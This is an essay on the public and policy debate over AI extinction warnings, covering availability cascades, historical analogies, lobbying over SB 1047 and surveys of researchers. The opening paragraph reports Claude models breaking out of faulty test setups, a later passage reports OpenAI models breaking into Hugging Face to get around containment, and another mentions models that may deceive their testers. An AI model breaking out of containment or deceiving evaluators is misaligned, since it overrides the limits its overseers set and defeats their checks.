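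The security approach has limits, and its supporters acknowledge some of them. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, told Hall that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way through. Existing defences were developed against human attackers, who need rest. Anthropic first described three break-ins by its Claude models as failures of operations more than of alignment. After finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, though its faulty test setups had given them the opportunity. Better isolation would probably have prevented these break-ins without making the models less reckless.

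### Availability cascades

The best-developed argument against alarm comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a whole society does this in an availability cascade, where a belief spreads because people keep repeating it and the repetition makes it seem more plausible.

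Two processes drive the cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people endorse a belief to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. For example, a newspaper reader with no opinion about AI might learn that 10 scientists are afraid, become afraid too and say so at work. A colleague would then count 11 worried people, although the reader had added no evidence. If another colleague hid their doubts, the agreement would look wider still. The people in this chain can all be acting reasonably, since relying on others is often the best an uninformed person can do.

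All of this can happen even when the belief is true. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor" about long-neglected problems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes the same point about Coxon's resignation post, which got more than 100 million views. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had received 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had made the audience more receptive in 2026, and he warns that a cascade amplifies a true warning as readily as a false one. The difference in views therefore doesn't show which researcher had the better evidence.

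Critics who call the fear of AI a cascade have given a reason to discount the number of people who repeat it, but they have not shown that the fear is mistaken. The example of researchers speaking up one after another inside a laboratory is also a reputational cascade, but those researchers had all formed the fear before they heard their colleagues. A minister learns something about the danger when a cascade reveals judgements that experts had already formed, but learns mostly about publicity when the cascade creates those judgements.

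### What alarm can cost

Cascades can produce badly aimed law. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, on the site of a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and in early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency found contamination that it did not consider threatening. Frightening newspaper stories continued, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests. New York's governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at state expense. In 1980 a study that reported chromosome damage was leaked to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. Those scientists later discredited the study, but before the end of 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

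By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved the site ever posed a significant risk. During the scare, people who questioned the alarming data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. A panel of experts reviewed the evidence in 1980 and endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its findings had no appreciable effect. The EPA had started drafting a clean-up law before the publicity began, so the scare helped to pass an existing proposal, as with Kefauver's drug bill. Campaigners who want a statute could call that a success, but Kuran and Sunstein object that fear decided where the money went. They would give civil servants more protection from public pressure and require peer review and cost-benefit analysis. People who expect superintelligence soon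 doubt there is enough time for those safeguards.

Putting a date on a warning can also damage researchers' credibility. Coxon told Wired that AI "could kill us all" before the end of 2030 and that its own developers believe this. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) worries that others will repeat the date and drop the "could". He points out that forecasting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from forecasting extinction by then. For extinction to follow, someone would have to deploy those capabilities, and they would have to defeat every safeguard and kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. He wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds.

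Researchers lose less credibility when a disaster they warned of doesn't happen if they called it possible rather than certain. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a listener thinks an estimate of exactly 10% and a sceptic's estimate of zero are equally likely to be right. If ten years pass safely, the listener's confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), because that estimate gave a safe decade a 90% probability and the sceptic's gave it 100%. A listener who had heard that AI will kill everyone within ten years would lose all confidence in the speaker, and perhaps in the next researcher too. Effective precautions make this problem worse, because a warning that prompts them will look wrong afterwards.

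Partisan sorting would work through smaller cascades, which Kuran and Sunstein note can stay within one group, such as activists who share a political aim. If the leaders of one party adopted the fear of extinction, its members would gain approval by repeating it, and members of the other party might gain approval by mocking it. Opinions about a technical danger would then follow party loyalty, and a bill could pass only if one party controlled the whole government. Critch and Krueger feared something like this in 2020.

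It hasn't clearly happened. In early 2025 Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast about "killer robots annihilating humanity", a question Soares took as somewhat dismissive. According to Lichtenberg, within about 48 hours of Coxon's post Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. Two senators' reactions are only weak evidence about voters, and politicians who agree that something is frightening often disagree when they have to vote on a remedy.

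A frightened public may also become fatalistic. People who expect a catastrophe and think they can do nothing about it have little reason to write to a legislator. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) finds signs of this in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This contrast is weak evidence of fatalism, because one person giving up a chatbot would not make anyone safer, and respondents may have held the belief too loosely to act on it.

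In 1946 Albert Einstein lent his name to a $1 million appeal to teach Americans the facts of atomic energy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) describes the scientists behind it as naive for assuming that people would act once they knew enough about the danger. Advocates of measured warnings take this as a reason to give the public a specific task along with the warning. Blunt speakers can do this too, as ControlAI did when it helped constituents write to their representatives.

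### The dispute over SB 1047

Supporters of California's SB 1047 still disagree about whether the bill was too alarming or not alarming enough. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules with real force. The first drafts had very little force, and the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. After the governor vetoed it, one of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a slightly weaker one might have become law. Soares concluded instead that politicians had never understood what the bill was for.

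A governor might veto a bill because it asks for too much, as the drafter believed, or because its stated purpose seems too small to justify a fight with the industry, as Soares's theory implies. The veto is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The drafter would have reduced the bill's demands on companies, while Soares would have strengthened them and had supporters explain the reasons more bluntly. California tried only one combination, modest demands with a mild explanation.

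Several kinds of evidence could separate the two theories:

- Accounts from the governor's advisers. The drafter's case improves if they remember that fewer duties would have won a signature, and Soares's improves if they never understood what danger the bill was for.
- A weaker successor. If the same governor signed a milder bill with an equally mild explanation, that would favour the drafter.
- An experiment in which legislative staff read the same bill, with half of them hearing that it is meant to prevent extinction and the other half hearing only about accidents. More support in the first half would favour Soares.
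- Opposition from politicians who fully accept that extinction is possible. This would count against Soares, because more explanation could not have won them over.

After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development gets out of control, Vice President J. D. Vance was unsure whether the government could pause AI development if that happened, and he worried that China might not pause too. Some of Nate Soares's friends saw this as a bad sign, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issue. But Vance's answer suggests that a politician can understand the danger and still hesitate to restrain companies.

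Both theories are too hard to disprove. Soares can treat opposition as evidence that nobody spoke bluntly enough, and the drafter can say that almost any failed bill was slightly too demanding.

### The Franck Report and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1945 seven scientists working on the secret atomic bomb project at the University of Chicago tried to warn the government privately. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they felt a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the chances of international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. But on 1 June an official committee had already concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning,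 according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). When James Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was away, and Stimson may never have seen it. On 16 June a panel of four senior physicists told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1945).

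The atomic scientists had more success with public campaigning. After the war they opposed the May-Johnson bill, which would have punished breaches of atomic secrecy with up to ten years in prison. The American Physical Society calls their public relations effort unprecedented. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, President Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and the Senate approved a rival one on 1 June 1946. The Franck Report reached a wide public only in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that censors had removed strictly political passages, and he could see no technical justification for the cuts.

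The Franck Report is a poor guide to private warnings about AI. The physicists who wrote it could not legally publish it, and the single government that controlled the weapon had almost decided to use it. AI researchers can usually choose between private and public channels, legislators agree to meet them, and several companies face a new decision with each model. The physicists could also estimate that one bomb would destroy about three square miles of a city, and they disagreed with the senior panel about policy, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether the danger is real.

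In July 1974 a group convened by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar to decide what should follow, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched safety measures to the type of experiment. Legislators proposed controls, but none became law. Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the meeting had few data, and that officials relaxed the rules as knowledge grew.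 After millions of experiments, nobody had documented a hazard to public health.

The scientists at Asilomar had an interest in the outcome, which the conference's admirers sometimes overlook. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, cites Berg's later admission that researchers had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field. Berg and Singer also acknowledge that the organisers deliberately left ethical and legal questions about genetic engineering off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications seemed far off.

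The comparison with AI fails mainly because the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. No public agency can do this to the frontier laboratories, which raise their own money. Biologists could also test whether altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and loosen the rules when the results were reassuring. Karnofsky worries that good test results may not be reassuring in AI, because systems may be deceptive. Competition between states is another difference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month later, required states to act.

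Asilomar is also hard to cite in support of milder warnings, because Berg's group asked for a complete halt to some experiments before anyone had been hurt, and got it. AI laboratories did not pause when researchers asked them to in March 2023.

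## The case that extinction warnings distract and serve the companies

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter that asked AI laboratories to pause, but it angered many researchers who study the damage AI already does. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports these researchers' objection that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. These critics want to hear far less about extinction, even from researchers who sincerely fear it, whereas people who prefer measured warnings mostly want researchers to express their fears differently.

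The critics' two complaints, that extinction warnings distract lawmakers and that they serve companies, can each be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A retired professor's warning could distract a legislature from discrimination without earning any company money, and a company could profit from a warning that didn't make anyone less worried about discrimination.

### What the warnings may push aside

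The charge of distraction covers three claims, which need different evidence:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about surveillance, discrimination and other present harms.
- Law: officials write rules for imagined future systems and neglect the systems already in use.
- Money and talent: funders, students and researchers move from present harms to extinction.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a general reason to expect all three. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and money goes to what a society treats as a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention tends to concentrate on the same issues. They were replying to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction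 from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they took the word "priority" literally. They pointed out that a large asteroid could also destroy humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is improbable and climate change is more pressing.

The Noema essay argues that someone who fears an AI system will escape human control has good reason to support legal restrictions on the open release of models and training data, but that these restrictions could make AI systems harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies dominate the market. This objection would hold even if legislators had unlimited time, because the harm would come from the rule itself. The essay accepts that some rules serve both aims, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. It also supports continuing some research on extinction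 and admits that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to safety.

The journal *Nature* published an editorial against the warnings in June 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' view that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editors also thought it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts other people out.

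Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds. Belshaw quotes her in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* as saying that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and many others already live with threats from AI systems. She said that waiting for a danger that also reaches the rich implies that these threats don't matter "until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". She is objecting to whose suffering prompts action, so a poll showing that concern about discrimination has held steady would not answer her.

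Critics renewed this argument after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that company heads present "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. For example, if an AI system recommends a fatal dose of a medicine and people think of it as a faulty product, the family's lawyer knows whom to sue. But a legislature may spend years deciding which special rules should apply if people think of the system as a mysterious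 new intelligence. Gebru's argument is particularly strong because it identifies a concrete loss to the public, the ability to hold companies liable under existing laws.

### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument in order to test it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, so the group isn't neutral, but it lays out its reasoning for anyone to check. Slightly rearranged, the argument runs:

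1. Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
6. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

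Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and could easily have caused both the investment and the alarm. The group found no evidence that the alarm caused the investment. There is some evidence, however, that fear had earlier helped to launch OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, early backers such as Elon Musk kept stressing the danger of extinction, and such fears were part of the justification for founding the company in 2015. But this doesn't show how much of the later investment fear attracted.

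The claim about executives also has a simpler explanation, which is that powerful companies dominate debates about regulation in most industries. Tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. Academics, politicians and campaigners who don't share the executives' financial interest also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies do not steer discussion towards the future, citing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". Google took the feature offline. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements with staff stopped them from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI wanted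 less discussion of harm in general, but this doesn't quite follow. A company might welcome a sweeping warning from its chief executive and still fear a detailed one from an engineer, because only the detailed one would help regulators decide what to investigate.

People who doubt the distraction argument note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent AI catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, so the record is now less one-sided. But such laws are evidence of distraction only if they caused laws on present harms to fail or be weakened.

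The argument depends on attention to one danger reducing attention to another. The group cites a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that online searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. In an experiment, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi likewise found that reading about existential risk didn't make people less concerned about present harms. The group accepts some trade-offs. For example, a laboratory could spend its money on removing biased and abusive text from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

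Evidence that attention to present harms didn't fall is weaker than it looks, because critics can say it would have grown faster without the warnings. Suppose a legislature used to hold 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and after a wave of warnings it holds 30, with 12 about extinction and 18 about present harms. A critic could say that without the warnings all 30 would have dealt with present harms, while a defender could say there would still be only 10 hearings, and the totals are consistent with both claims. An experiment can settle this for public concern by comparing people who read a warning with people who don't, but nobody can observe what the United States would have done if researchers hadn't issued warnings.

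The claim about money and talent is the hardest to check, because steady funding for existing ethics organisations doesn't show whether talented students are choosing other subjects. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who study present harms complain that people worried about extinction have recruited college students more effectively and placed more sympathisers in influential posts. Some of the people they complain about deny any such imbalance.

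This dispute rests on a disagreement about probability. Time that ministers spend on extinction is wasted if the chance of it is minute, but if the chance is above 10%, as Evan Hubinger believes, that time may be well spent and not a distraction, even when it is taken from other subjects. The comparison with asteroids can therefore persuade only people who already think the danger is remote. Richards and colleagues see this, and spend much of their essay arguing that it is remote. They reason that a superintelligence would need people to supply its power and chips, so it would have cause to keep them alive until the economy ran without human labour, and they expect people would see that change coming. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could probably obtain resources without people's willing help, by trading on financial markets or manipulating the public.

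### How a warning could help to sell AI

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour explains why a company would tell customers that its product may kill them. People who say their work might end humanity also imply that it is extremely important and deserves enormous investment. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

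In Undark in 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave two reasons to be suspicious of extinction warnings. First, talking about a hypothetical danger costs a company much less than fixing the errors, bias, surveillance and job losses its products cause now. Second, a product that could end the world must be very powerful, so businesses that don't buy it may fear falling behind. Calo predicted that efforts to reduce extinction risk would amount to vague papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. This was too pessimistic, since several American states now impose binding safety duties on the largest developers, though critics call those duties light.

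Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people who don't know the technology more willing to accept its mistakes. On this view, the warnings help cause present harms as well as distracting from them.

Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that AI companies have spent years cultivating a myth of very clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks this is why, when a 27-year-old researcher resigned with a warning, journalists assumed that the people who build AI must know best and hardly asked where their beliefs came from. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has made a similar complaint about how the news presents expertise. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist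 Alex Hanna argue that both "boosters", who expect AI to bring great benefits, and "doomers", who expect catastrophe, greatly exaggerate what the technology can do.

That last charge has become harder to defend. Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from existing models to a system able to get around people's efforts to contain it. OpenAI's models later got around such efforts when they broke into Hugging Face, although that is a long way from causing extinction. Seymour also objects that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat, so researchers mistake a regular pattern in its behaviour for a purpose. He may be right about purposes, but a system without them can still do damage, just as a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house.

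The marketing theory is difficult to test because it can explain almost anything a company does. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially for a public share sale, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and somebody could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". A slowdown would presumably cost Anthropic sales, which suggests that the proposal was sincere. But the conditions Anthropic attached made a slowdown unlikely, and the proposal reminded investors how powerful its products were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the idea that the industry merely has a publicity problem. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold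 War playbook*, he calls public concern justified and considers openness about real risks part of democratic accountability.

A better test would be whether customers buy more, or investors pay more, after a company issues a warning. The rapid growth of AI companies during years of warnings shows at most that the warnings didn't prevent it.

### Two opposite kinds of regulatory capture

Critics also say that the warnings help companies get the rules they want, but they disagree about which rules those are. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture that would leave a few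 companies in control of AI. The worry is that heavy rules would hurt small companies more than large ones. A licence that costs $20 million a year, for example, would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but would force a start-up with ten employees to close.

Gebru applies the same term, regulatory capture, to light regulation. She thinks the companies want to regulate themselves and escape the laws that apply to everyone else.

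The two theories predict different lobbying. A company trying to shut out rivals would support licences, tough tests and duties that also fall on small developers, while one trying to avoid control would oppose strict bills and propose weak ones. Ng and LeCun's theory gained some support in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. But Calo noted that in the same month Altman warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome.

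### What the companies lobbied for

The dispute over SB 1047 in 2024 counts against the idea that large companies wanted heavy rules. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have had little direct effect on small developers, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, so it may have wanted strict rules at that level.

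California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would be unlikely to praise an exemption for them. But a law that requires companies to do what they already do places little burden on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, found a general pattern in which the strictest state bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws still have some value, because a state can punish a company for breaking a statute but not for abandoning a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

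In June 2026 the leading companies published proposals for federal law. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI released its blueprint on 2 June, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic published a framework under which governments could block dangerous AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk, while Congress negotiated over whether to override state AI laws.

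Anthropic was also turning its ideas into a bill for members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe its main terms:

- Evaluators: outside evaluators would check the companies' models and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would have to register but would not need a licence, and the company under review could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.
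- Blocking a model: the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.
- Threshold: the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
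- Pre-emption, meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same subject: the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. He found Anthropic's draft much weaker, chiefly because it set no standards for evaluators and made a dangerous model hard to block. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make it even harder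 to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim found some parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, failures of containment and AI systems that carry out AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded publicly, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law, and that its thresholds came from existing Californian rules. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that the power is never used. He promised to revise the wording on pre-emption. He also compared the court procedure with emergency action on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with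 frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

The draft fits Gebru's theory better than Ng's or LeCun's. Cheap evaluations, no licences and a high bar for blocking a model would all suit a company that wanted to avoid control, but would do little to keep rivals out. The draft also shows the sort of mismatch that Nate Soares calls "fishy". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, yet the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Tightening the rules would have taken another act of Congress.

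A company that circulates such a bill could still sincerely fear extinction. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that wanted protection after a capricious administration had targeted it. Such a company has good reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The draft is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than of its beliefs. The response to the draft also shows that people who fear catastrophe don't necessarily serve the company's interests. Much of the most detailed criticism came from AI safety advocates, who wanted stricter rules because they believed the warnings.

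### Executives, employees and academics

Executives have the most obvious interest in how the public sees AI, because their companies sell it and will have to follow the rules. Employees often own shares too, but those who resign to speak may lose income, and some have given up equity. The motives of employees who stay are harder to judge. Seymour asks why a senior employee would make a statement like Hubinger's with the company's apparent approval, though he doesn't doubt that Hubinger and Coxon believe what they say.

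Academics such as Yoshua Bengio have no chatbot to sell, although a frightening subject may bring them grants and invitations. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Calo knew many of the people who signed the 2023 statement and thought most were genuinely concerned.

Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk may benefit technology companies by making their products sound powerful, helping them recruit, attracting investors, and drawing regulators away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. They conclude that well-meaning academics may promote corporate interests without intending to. They withheld their source for that conclusion because the topic is sensitive, so readers cannot check it. Some critics would be content if people who warn of extinction acknowledged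 that companies benefit.

Companies can also gain from reassurance about AI's risks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, as Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and doubted many of the more futuristic predictions. LeCun worked for Meta, which was then giving its models away, when he accused its competitors of regulatory capture. Dismissing Amodei's fear because an AI company pays him would mean dismissing these doubts too. It is better to judge the arguments themselves, and to consider a speaker's interests mainly when deciding how much to trust claims that outsiders can't check.

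### The same argument for opposite ends

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposes most regulation of AI, distinguished between motives in a similar way in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed an economist's account of American alcohol bans, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal drink. He compared people who sincerely worry about AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a protected market to the bootleggers. He proposed letting companies build AI as fast as they can. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. He favours little or no regulation, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

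Left-wing critics describe the same manipulation and want far more control over the companies. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), for example, says the industry uses the threat of apocalypse to misdirect opposition and regulation. A legislator who accepts that the warnings are corporate propaganda might therefore vote to enforce liability and civil-rights law more strictly, or to leave the industry alone. The argument is about who benefits from a warning, so it gives no reason to prefer either vote.

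The left is divided over whether to dismiss the danger. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in Jacobin, accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that managing them will require challenging the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the companies' own warnings against them and asks why private firms should have such power over the human future.

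## Whether the warnings speak for the field and can guide law

Some critics of extinction warnings also doubt that the people who issue them speak for their colleagues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or something comparably bad at 5%. The first result makes the field look less worried than the second does.

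### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) sampled people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of them and received 4,260 usable responses, about three-quarters from universities and research organisations. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about the greatest worry. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into categories, and the team refined the list, then coded every answer by hand, assigning some to as many as three categories.

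The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%), compared with 3.4% for existential risk. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" that people may use badly, and that public debate exaggerates how much researchers fear extinction.

The 3.4% for existential risk is easy to misread, because with about 50 categories every share was going to be small. Only 4.5% named bias, 4.0% privacy and 3.8% inequality, and few people would conclude that AI researchers don't care about these. Fears close to extinction were also counted under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, but the real total is probably lower, because one answer could count in several categories and some answers about alignment concerned decisions that people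 already hand to AI systems.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, accepts that the 3% who named existential risk are an incomplete measure of concern, since a larger group worried about control or alignment. About the same share named existential risk in universities as in industry, so the fear does not seem limited to people whose employers might profit from it.

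About half the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Some 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. People's greatest worry therefore depends partly on how capable they expect AI to become, and expectations have risen since 2024. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected nine months earlier, so the UCL result may already be out of date.

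### What probability they give

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the AI Impacts survey of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 the researchers emailed them, offering $50 to take part, and got 2,778 responses, about 15% of those they reached. The researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

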